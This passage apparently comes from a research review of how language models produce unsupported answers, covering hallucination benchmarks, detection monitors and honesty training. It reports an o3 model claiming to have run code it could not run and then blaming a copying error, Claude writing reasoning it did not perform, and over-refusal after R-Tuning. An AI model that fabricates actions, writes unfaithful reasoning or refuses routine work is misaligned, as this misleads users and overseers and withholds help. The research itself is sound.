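| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
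|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.0% | 23.9% | 16.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |

GPT-OSS's answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. It accepted fewer than 5% of the invented names when asked whether they existed, but gave a location for 80% when the question began "Where did". That wording assumes the event happened, so the prompt already contains part of the false claim and the model adds the location.

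Some larger models answered far more often than smaller ones in the same family. Llama 3 70B did so compared with the 8B model, as did Qwen 3 32B compared with Qwen 3 14B. Models that reason before answering also had high rates, but longer reasoning alone doesn't explain them, because GPT-OSS answered less often with medium reasoning than with low reasoning. Specialist training had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, MedGemma answered 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model it came from. On invented legal terms, SaulLM answered 90% of the time, compared with 64% for its general counterpart.

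Some of these answers may be reasonable readings of the words. For example, one invented term is "levamisole dermatitis", and levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin. A model that explains the term as a skin reaction to levamisole combines two pieces of stored knowledge, and its explanation could be correct even though the exact phrase was missing from Dolma. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that some of their concepts may exist outside Dolma, which has little text from after 2023.

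The benchmark also misses some invented claims because it counts any reply that declines to answer as a success. The researchers checked 64 such replies by hand, and 11 contained a false claim about a related subject.

Jung and Gonen tested whether the results apply to real topics by comparing the invented concepts with rare real ones, which appeared at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and sample, how often models declined to answer about invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with how often they declined for rare ones, and at 0.322 for common ones. They conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones.

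The correlation is good evidence that models which readily answer questions about invented concepts will also readily answer questions about rare ones. It doesn't show how many of the answers about rare concepts are false, because it measures only how often models decline, and a model may know some rare facts. PhantomBench is therefore more useful for comparing models' willingness to answer than for predicting their error rates.

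A model can also have a low rate because it often declines to answer in general. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B declined most often for invented concepts, but they also tended to decline more often for common ones.

### Current commercial models

Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer a leading model, and more recent figures come mainly from system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes results on 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult questions written by people. The model had no web search or other tools. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, reports that Mythos Preview was right on 60.1% of the questions and unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, was right on 41%.

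According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the newer model declines fewer questions than Mythos 5 when it has no access to documents or search, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. These results predate Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes three results from its AA-Omniscience benchmark. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. The non-hallucination rate measures how often a model declines instead of answering wrongly. According to CodingFleet, a software company's site, the index rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and does not penalize declining, so a score of 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI,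 reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the index and on accuracy but fifteenth on the non-hallucination rate.

OpenAI's results are harder to interpret. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives "barely any details" about its internal hallucination test and omits the number of questions. The margin of error depends on that number. For a measured rate of 10%, it is about 4 percentage points with 200 questions but less than 1 point with 5,000.

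An error rate can change a lot depending on whether claims or responses are counted. In earlier OpenAI figures from the card for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error, according to the news site AIgazine. Both figures can be true because a response usually contains many claims. The prompts resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which helps explain why the rates are much lower than on tests of difficult questions.

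### How equal accuracy can hide different errors

Consider three models that each receive 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 75% | 30 |
| Model B | 60 | 5 | 35 | 5% | 12.5% | 55 |
| Model C | 80 | 18 | 2 | 18% | 90% | 62 |

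Models A and B have the same accuracy, but A gives six times as many wrong answers. When A lacks the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one, while B usually declines to answer.

Model C shows why Fable 5 could rank first on two measures and fifteenth on another. C has the best accuracy and the best balance of right and wrong answers, and it makes fewer errors than A. But it almost never declines to answer, so it gives wrong answers to 90% of the questions it doesn't get right. Wrong answers as a share of all questions are the better measure of how often a model will mislead its users. Wrong answers as a share of the questions a model doesn't get right are more useful for studying what it does when it lacks an answer, which is closer to the problem of untraced answers.

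The same calculation works for published results. The SimpleQA figures come from Kalai and colleagues, and the Claude figures from the summary of Anthropic's card.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Declined or unsure | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 100Q-Hard | 60.1% | 27.0% | 12.9% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, a multilingual test | 32.7% | 12.1% | 55.2% | 18% |
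| Qwen3.5-35B, questions from Pham and Tran | 43.4% | 44.6% | 12.0% | 79% |
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 25% |

The two results for Mythos Preview differ almost as much as results for different models. Of the questions it didn't get right, it gave wrong answers to about two-thirds on 100Q-Hard but fewer than one-fifth on the multilingual test. Even this rate, which leaves out correct answers, describes a model on a particular test rather than a fixed tendency to guess.

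Wrong answers can also differ in kind. *The Character of Confabulation* (2026) points out that a model that declines two-thirds of questions can have the same accuracy as one that invents answers to two-thirds. To describe such differences, the study borrows a distinction that Michael Kopelman made in 1987 when he examined false memories in patients with Alzheimer's disease and Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. Spontaneous confabulations are confident, elaborate and coherent, while provoked ones are briefer wrong answers to direct questions.

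The study measures this distinction in three ways: how concentrated the model's token probabilities are, as a sign of confident delivery; how much detail surrounds the answer; and how far the model's stated confidence exceeds or falls short of its actual reliability. The study uses these to sort each output into one of six categories. On 50 human-labeled examples, the agreement was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

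The researchers analyzed 200 TriviaQA outputs from a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. With reasoning switched on, the model attempted every question and invented answers to 66% of them. They classed 29% of the outputs as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked. With reasoning switched off, the model declined to answer 69% of the questions.

Accuracy in this experiment was 17% with reasoning and 3% without, so the opening example, in which accuracy was equal, is an illustration rather than a result. The experiment does show that accuracy can rise while invented answers rise much more. It also shows that a single error rate can combine brief wrong answers with long, convincing ones, which may be more likely to mislead a reader. But every output replied to a direct question, so "spontaneous" describes only the style of an answer. Neither label distinguishes a guess from something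 false that the model had learned.

### Correct guesses and learned mistakes

An error rate leaves out guesses that turn out to be right. Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions and guesses the other 50, and one guess in five is right. It gets 40 questions wrong, but 50 of its answers are untraced. The error rate would miss half of the untraced answers on yes-or-no questions, where half of random guesses are right, but almost none on questions about exact birthdays. The undercount may be large for questions with helpful cues, as in many of the prompts that Saynova and colleagues re-examined.

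Error rates also include wrong answers that have a source, such as outdated facts and the package names that Ravichander and colleagues found in public training text. Cheang and colleagues found that 14–16% of the errors they examined drew on real associations. The two problems bias the measured rate in opposite directions, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

These rates also don't carry over directly to everyday use, where people ask many questions that a model can easily answer. If 5% of someone's questions were beyond a model's knowledge, and it answered 68% of those wrongly, that would produce wrong answers to 3.4% of all questions. The 5% is hypothetical, and the real share would vary with the user and the subject. Web search would also change the result. Jung and Gonen noticed that it often helped commercial chatbots decline questions about invented concepts, probably because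 the search found nothing.

Pham and Tran's benchmark, GRACE, could help researchers get closer to a real rate. It presents each question with four versions of the supporting information, one of which lacks a link needed to reach the answer. It also records what the model answers without any supporting information. Researchers could select the questions that a model fails without that information, give it the incomplete version, and count how often it answers. They could then check the correct answers for guesses too, because the model would have failed those questions from memory and the prompt would lack a needed link.

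## Can monitors detect them?

A model's error rate over many questions doesn't show which answers are guesses. A monitor is a program that scores each answer for how likely it is to be wrong. It may compare several answers to the same question, or read the model's hidden states or written reasoning.

Researchers almost always test monitors on false answers rather than untraced ones. These tests count lucky guesses as correct and learned mistakes as errors, so the scores only roughly measure how well monitors detect untraced answers.

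### Comparing several answers

Semantic entropy relies on the idea that a model usually repeats a fact it has stored but varies its guesses. Farquhar and colleagues developed it to catch wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next, and later studies often use it as a baseline. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a simple version:

1. Ask the model the same question *K* times, with random sampling switched on.
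2. Have a second model compare the answers in pairs. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other.
3. Divide the number of answers in each group by *K* to get the group's share, *p*.
4. Compute the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*.

Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each:

| Question | Answers, grouped by meaning | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Barack Obama born? | Honolulu 10 | 0 |
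| Where was Brenda Johnston born? | Portland 4, Cleveland 3, Dallas 2, Tampa 1 | 1.28 |

The second figure is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1). Ten different cities would give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30. *HalluScan* divides by this maximum, so the two questions score 0 and 0.56.

Grouping matters because a model can word the same answer in many ways. If the ten answers about Obama had ten different wordings, such as "Honolulu" and "He was born in Honolulu", entropy calculated from the exact words would be 2.30, the same as for ten different cities. Grouping can also go wrong. "Honolulu" implies "Hawaii" but not the reverse, so a model that alternates between them gets a score above zero although both answers are true.

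### Wrong answers that repeat

*HalluScan* treats low entropy as a sign that an answer has a factual basis. But if the model answered "Portland" all ten times when asked about Brenda Johnston, the entropy would also be zero.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured how often a model's sampled answers all had the same meaning when the model got a question wrong. Across seven datasets, the rate ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on a set of financial summaries. The rate for summaries may be so high because summaries of the same document tend to resemble one another, even when they contain an error.

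These shares limit how well semantic entropy can detect wrong answers. A wrong answer with zero entropy can at best tie with a right one, and AUROC counts a tie as half. If *f* is the share of wrong answers with zero entropy, the highest possible AUROC is 1 − *f*/2. That is about 0.8 for AmbigQA and 0.505 for the financial summaries, where the method can do almost no better than guessing.

Token probabilities can help identify wrong answers even when all the samples have the same meaning. In such cases, on six of the seven datasets, the model typically gave lower probabilities to its tokens when the answer was wrong. Comparing samples and checking token probabilities both fail if the model repeats a false answer and gives each token a high probability.

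*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts wrong answers by whether the model had stored the right fact and how certain it was of its answer.

| | Model has the right fact | Model lacks the right fact |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | "Certainty misalignment" | "Uninformed guess" |
| Low certainty | "Hesitation" | "Informed hedging" |

The researchers measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and counted an answer as high-certainty if it passed the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. When models had the right fact but still gave a wrong answer, 9–43% of the errors were high-certainty, depending on the model, question set and measure. With semantic entropy, the share for Mistral-7B was 11% on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions. For the version trained to follow instructions, it was 23% and 31%.

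Different prompts led to confident errors on the same questions much more often than chance would predict, so random noise doesn't explain these errors. Methods that make a model abstain when its certainty is low worked well on errors in general but poorly on confident ones.

The 9–43% figure covers only errors where the model has the right fact. A confident "Portland" for Brenda Johnston would be an uninformed guess, which the study's certainty figures exclude. Even a count of errors where the model lacks the right fact would not give the rate of confident guesses, because it would include false facts the model had learned.

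Asking the question in different words can expose some errors that repeating the same wording misses. Kim and colleagues found that, for errors that rewording could fix, each rewording typically worked about 15% of the time. If rewordings succeeded independently at that rate, ten of them would produce at least one right answer about 80% of the time, and the disagreement between answers would show that something was wrong. A guess that stays the same under every rewording would still have zero entropy.

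False text in the prompt can also make a model more certain of a wrong answer. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, asked Qwen2.5-7B who the US president was. Without context, it began its answer with "Joe", which was out of date but matched its training. Given the false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it began with "Oliver". The paper's scores for the leading tokens imply a probability of about 98% for "Joe" and more than 99.99% for the first token of "Oliver".

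In a broader test, a language model inserted plausible errors into passages for 3,000 questions. Three models then answered each question 15 times with no passage, with the correct passage and with the altered one. When the altered passage led a model to wrong answers on questions it otherwise mostly got right, its uncertainty fell. These wrong answers come from the prompt, so they don't count as untraced. But they show that low uncertainty means only that something strongly favors the answer, whether a stored fact, a false sentence or a misleading association.

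### Flagging invented details as the model writes

A probe can check an answer while the model writes it, without asking the question again. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details in long responses.

The training data came from models' detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people, publications and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet marked the details in each answer and searched the web for evidence. Details it could not confirm counted as invented. The probe gives every token a probability of being part of an invented detail, and the detail's score is the highest among its tokens. Using the highest helps because the mistake may be in a single token. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits may be wrong.

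The researchers tested an ordinary linear probe and a stronger one with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's layers. The table shows AUROC scores for Llama-3.3-70B. The last column is the share of errors the LoRA probe caught at a threshold that also flagged 10% of correct items.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Errors caught by LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
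| LongFact, long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The training data included no questions from HealthBench or MATH, so the probes had learned more than the style of their training questions. Simpler methods can do nearly as well on short answers. On TriviaQA with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of the next-token probabilities scored 0.94, against 0.92 for the linear probe and 0.97 for the LoRA probe.

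If 10 of every 100 details in a text are invented, a probe with a 72% catch rate would flag about 7 of them along with 9 real ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues also used their probes to stop a model from answering when the score became too high. On SimpleQA, the remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers. They conclude that the method isn't reliable enough for practical use.

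Mistakes in the labels make the scores less certain. Claude's labels agreed with a person's in 84% of 50 cases. In another test, Claude found 81% of the errors planted in Wikipedia passages and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

The probes are also less suited to catching false relations between real things. In "Barack Obama was born in Chicago", both names are real, so there is no invented name to flag. The probes may catch some of these errors because the labels sometimes cover a whole phrase, but Obeso and colleagues describe false relations as the main limit of their approach.

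Probes have a less consistent advantage in smaller studies. On TriviaQA, the best probes that Zhou and colleagues trained scored between 0.78 and 0.82 on three models. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.77 to 0.81, which was 0.01 to 0.04 less than the probes. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, probes had a clear lead on two models, but on the third they scored 0.73 and an uncertainty score reached 0.79. These tests did not use the altered passages, so they don't show whether a probe would catch the confident errors that false text causes.

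### A few neurons that predict errors

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons that predict a wrong answer. They asked each model TriviaQA questions, ten times each, and kept 1,000 that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the key words of the answer. A classifier penalized for using many neurons selected fewer than 0.1% of them.

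They tested the selected neurons on new TriviaQA questions and on questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". Each test had equal numbers of hallucinated and acceptable responses, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | TriviaQA | Invented things | Invented things, random neurons |
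|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 96.7% | 69.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |

The results for invented things are the most relevant to untraced answers, and they vary widely. In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected neurons did worse than random ones. In Mistral-7B, random neurons reached 80.9%, so the task must have been fairly easy. A question about the invented "volor pri octacap" has no correct factual answer, so the acceptable responses were presumably refusals. If so, a classifier could do well by distinguishing answers from refusals, which anyone can do by reading the text.

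Gao and colleagues believe that the neurons represent a tendency to comply with requests rather than factual errors. When they increased the neurons' activity, models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, such as a question about a cat's feathers, and to give up a correct answer when a user objected. The models also became more likely to follow harmful instructions. A monitor built on such neurons could detect answers driven by this tendency, but it would be less able to detect wrong answers that arise without it.

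### Does a probe read the model or the question?

A probe can also predict errors without detecting anything about the model's stored knowledge. If a model is good at geography and bad at film history, a probe can score well by detecting which questions are about films. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) measured how much such shortcuts contribute to a probe's score.

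Seo and colleagues gave the questions to sBERT, a small text encoder with 22.7 million weights, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. sBERT has no access to Llama and probably stores few facts, so any success the classifier has should come from the question. The researchers subtracted the classifier's score from that of a probe on Llama's hidden states and treated the difference as the part of the probe's score that reflects Llama's own knowledge. The table shows AUROC on ParaRel.

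| Training and test questions | Question only | Probe on hidden states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same categories | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| From different categories | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

In the first test, the question alone accounts for about 84% of the probe's advantage over guessing. The share falls to 37% when the test questions come from new categories, but the probe is then much less accurate. The result was similar for Llama-3-70B, where the probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.69.

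A much simpler signal worked better on the new categories. The researchers told the model to answer in one word and used the probabilities of its top choices for the first token. This signal scored 0.73 for the 8B model and 0.75 for the 70B model.

The subtraction is only approximate. sBERT may recognize some famous names, and a probe can use information about the model's knowledge that overlaps with what the question reveals. If the model knows little about films, a probe that detects this isn't wrong, but it will give every question about an obscure film a similar score, including the ones the model can answer.

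The critique applies most directly to probes that predict an error before the model answers, the kind Seo and colleagues tested. The entity probes can also read the answer, and familiar categories can't easily explain their good results on medical questions. A shortcut based on popularity, which worked well in Cheang and colleagues' test, could still carry over between subjects, because every subject has obscure names.

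### Do hidden states encode truth or recall?

Some researchers believe hidden states contain a signal for whether a statement is true. Others, including Cheang and colleagues, believe the signal mainly shows whether the model is drawing on what it has learned.

The best evidence for a truth signal comes from cases where the model has the relevant fact. Simhi and colleagues trained probes to separate right answers from wrong ones that a model gave despite having the right fact. The probes worked almost as well (within 5%) under prompts they had not been trained on. Because the model had the fact in both groups, a probe that detected only missing knowledge could not have told the two groups apart. The results on mathematics problems also support a signal that tracks more than missing knowledge, since a wrong solution is often a mistake in reasoning rather than a failure to recall a fact.

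Cheang and colleagues found that probes do much worse when a false answer draws on real associations, suggesting that probes detect recall. Steering also seems to depend on what a model has stored. Simhi and colleagues pushed hidden states in the direction typical of correct answers, which corrected 13–21% of errors on TriviaQA where the model had stored the fact but only 5–7% where it hadn't.

Another result fits both views. Obeso and colleagues had one model read text written by another. A probe on the reading model detected the other model's errors almost as well as the reading model's own, with scores typically 0.02–0.04 lower. The probe could not have measured how the other model produced the text, so it must have relied on how the reading model processed the claims. Probes on larger models did better, perhaps because those models store more knowledge.

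A model's hidden states cannot show whether an answer is true if the model never learned the relevant fact or learned it wrongly. At best, they can show whether the answer agrees with what the model has stored, and the evidence suggests that they do this only partially. The best probe did better than guessing even on associated hallucinations, so the hidden states carry some signal beyond how strongly an answer depends on the subject, but that signal is too weak to be reliable.

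### What models write about their reasoning

The easiest way for outsiders to monitor a model is to read its written reasoning, because that requires no access to its hidden states. This works only if the reasoning describes what the model did.

Lindsey and colleagues found that a model's written steps sometimes don't show how it got its answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a result that depended on the cosine of a large number, which the model could not easily calculate. It wrote down a value as if it had worked it out, but the researchers' tracing found no sign of the calculation. In another version, the user said they had got 4 as the final answer. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. In both cases, the written steps looked like ordinary arithmetic.

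Models can also invent actions. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research lab Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. When asked for a random prime number, o3 claimed to have used Python to find and test one. The number wasn't prime, and when the user pointed this out, o3 blamed a copying mistake. In some conversations, it also claimed to have run code on its own laptop. One possible cause is that the system removed o3's earlier reasoning from the conversation before each new message. If a user then asks how the model got a number, it has no record of its reasoning, so its explanation is also an untraced answer.

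Newer models often leave out relevant information too. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on multiple-choice questions that all five could answer correctly on their own. Each question came with a document that supported a wrong answer, and the models had to pick an answer and justify it in a few sentences. Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model knew.

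The written reasoning and the justification often differed. For Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, mentions of the conflict were much more common in the reasoning than in the justification, so a user who saw only the justification would miss many of these warnings. For Claude, they were more common in the justification. A monitor that reads only one of the two texts will therefore miss more of these mentions in some models than in others.

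A second experiment used the false documents in realistic requests, such as one to draft an official leaflet. As the documents became more plausible, and their errors harder for users to notice, the share of responses that mentioned the conflict fell from nearly all to about 25%.

This is indirect evidence about untraced answers, because each question had two sources and the models only had to report that the sources disagreed. When neither source has the answer, there is no conflict to report. Reporting a missing fact might be easier, since models decline many questions. But a model that often fails to mention a contradiction it noted in its own reasoning may also fail to mention that it is guessing.

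### Asking a model to check a claim

A monitor can also prompt a model to judge whether a statement is true. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, had models write true sentences and then make each one false by changing a keyword. For example, a sentence about the Scottish musician Paul Mounsey became false when "Scotland" was changed to "Ireland". The same model then had to classify each sentence by whether it contained misinformation.

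GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered immediately and 58.2% when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4 Turbo gave almost the same results. Reasoning also increased false alarms. The published figures imply that GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected about 4% of true sentences without reasoning and 11% with it.

The check works less well where the model is most likely to guess. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80% of errors about geography and companies but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment, and it did better on popular subjects. The title's phrase "own hallucinations" is an overstatement, because the false sentences were deliberate changes rather than mistakes the model had made by itself. When the researchers hid the changed word and asked the model to fill the gap, it chose the same false word only 3.17% of the time.

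Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always help. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) altered expert answers to science questions from Reddit, for example by changing "DNA" to "RNA", and asked models to find the errors. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemma-3-27B's F1 score from 0.71 to 0.64. GPT-4o judged single answers with 67% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 60% when it saw the true and false versions side by side, although a comparison should make the difference easier to find.

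The open models also had trouble locating the errors. In about 61% of their wrong attempts, they pointed to words unrelated to the mistake, often technical terms. A judge can therefore reject a false answer for the wrong reason, and a score based only on its verdict would count this as a success.

Newer models probably do better than these old ones, but a checker that relies on its own memory still cannot confirm a fact it never learned. Checking Brenda Johnston's birthplace would require a document or a search.

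### What gets past a monitor

How much a monitor helps depends on which errors the model makes. In Cheang and colleagues' test, 100 answers from Llama-3-8B about the most popular people would include about 52 correct ones, 14 associated hallucinations and 34 unassociated ones. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the unassociated hallucinations and 30% of the associated ones, and wrongly flags 10% of the correct answers. These rates are assumptions that reflect how much harder associated hallucinations are to detect.

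| | Before monitoring | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52 | 5.2 | 46.8 |
| Associated hallucinations | 14 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 34 | 30.6 | 3.4 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Monitoring reduces the share of wrong answers from 48% to 22% (13.2 of the 60 answers that pass). But associated hallucinations make up 74% of the remaining errors (9.8 of 13.2), compared with 29% before monitoring. These errors are mostly plausible, such as giving a person's birthplace as a city where they once lived. Users may be less likely to check an answer that has passed the monitor.

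For the least popular people, 100 answers would include about 5 correct ones, 1 associated hallucination and 94 unassociated ones. The same monitor, with its 90% catch rate for unassociated hallucinations, would flag 85 of the 95 errors. But about 69% of the roughly 15 answers that passed would still be false, because the model had so few correct answers to begin with.

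## Can honesty training prevent them?

A monitor leaves the model unchanged and flags some of its answers. Developers can also train the model itself to decline, or at least to express doubt, when it lacks a fact. An early method of this kind, R-Tuning, teaches by example. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, describe four steps:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set once.
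2. Put the questions it gets right in a "certain" group and the rest in an "uncertain" group.
3. After each question and its correct answer, ask whether the model is sure that it answered from its own knowledge. Add the reply "I am sure" for the certain group and "I am unsure" for the uncertain one.
4. Fine-tune the model on the resulting text.

A simpler version replaces the answers in the uncertain group with an expression such as "I don't know".

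Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 13 billion weights on unanswerable questions, such as ones about invented concepts. After R-Tuning, the models refused 87–99% of these questions. Models given ordinary fine-tuning refused 1–35%, and the original models refused 2–28%, even though the prompts for both groups included the option to refuse.

These questions can't reveal over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) later trained a model with the "I don't know" version on factual questions and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It declined 91.3% of them, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% before training to 2.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions also cut accuracy to 16.3%, without producing any refusals. A version that trained the model on its own written reasoning kept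 accuracy at 79.5%, so much of the drop in accuracy probably came from training on short answers without reasoning.

R-Tuning also depends on how well step 2 identifies the model's stored knowledge. With four options per question, a blind guess goes into the certain group a quarter of the time, and R-Tuning then trains the model to label that guess "sure".

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to give correct answers whether or not it has stored the facts. Researchers suspected that this encourages guessing, since it rewards specific answers that the model's stored knowledge doesn't support.

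Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on different mixes of facts it knew and facts it didn't. They called a fact unknown if the model answered the question wrong in all 170 attempts. The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones, but as it learned them, it got more of the test questions wrong. Test accuracy fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each tenth of the training set that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned. When they trained the model only on unknown facts until it had memorized all of them, its accuracy on facts it had reliably known before fell to 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when they stopped the training early.

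They then took a training set in which half the facts were unknown and replaced the answers for those facts with "I don't know". The table compares the results after early stopping, converted to shares of all test questions.

| Answers to unknown questions in training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

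The change removed about five wrong answers for every right answer lost.

Whether a model learns to decline unfamiliar questions depends on which training questions are labeled "I don't know." Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned three copies of Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA. The first was trained only on correct answers, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it learned to decline similar ones. The third was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, and it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often.

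Kang and colleagues explain this as a blind guess that the model learns during fine-tuning. A model that can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions can still reduce its errors by learning what those answers usually look like. A multiple-choice experiment supports this. When the correct answer to every unfamiliar training question was either B or C, the model moved towards an even split between B and C on unfamiliar test questions, whatever the right answer was.

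Later work suggests that learning new facts during fine-tuning also causes some of the errors. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of known and unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown ones. Training on known facts alone caused no such fall.

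Kaplan and colleagues taught models invented facts, such as that a city called Bergadena is in Greece. Afterwards the models made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new names were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42", the models forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million facts. If the training had taught a general habit of guessing, the mistakes should have appeared in both cases, so Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar names. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a related finding that newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

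The two explanations are compatible. Kaplan and colleagues counted errors only on questions the model had previously answered correctly, while Kang and colleagues focused mainly on unfamiliar questions. Fine-tuning could damage stored facts and also teach a model how to guess when it has no relevant fact stored.

Self-distillation reduces interference by penalizing a model during training for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. When Kaplan and colleagues used it, the loss of known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty. On a more realistic set of instructions, the loss fell from 7.4 points to 1.7. The method doesn't teach the model to decline when it has no stored answer.

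### Scoring refusals between right and wrong answers

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to decline without anyone labelling the questions it can't answer. TruthRL gives a correct answer +1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, the expected reward for answering is:

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

This is above zero when *p* is greater than 0.5, so answering pays only if the answer is more likely right than wrong.

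TruthRL uses GRPO, which compares a model's attempts at the same question. A correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. Suppose a model tries eight times to say where Brenda Johnston was born, declining twice and naming a wrong city six times. The average score is −0.75, so the refusals are above average and become more likely. If it answers a question about Barack Obama correctly six times and declines twice, the average is 0.75, and the refusals become less likely. But if all eight attempts name a wrong city, they all score −1. None is above average, so that question does nothing to discourage the guess. The method therefore needs a model that already declines occasionally.

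Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the CRAG set and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows Llama's results when it answered without retrieved documents.

| Question set | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 40.1% | 38.7% | 44.5% | 16.3% |
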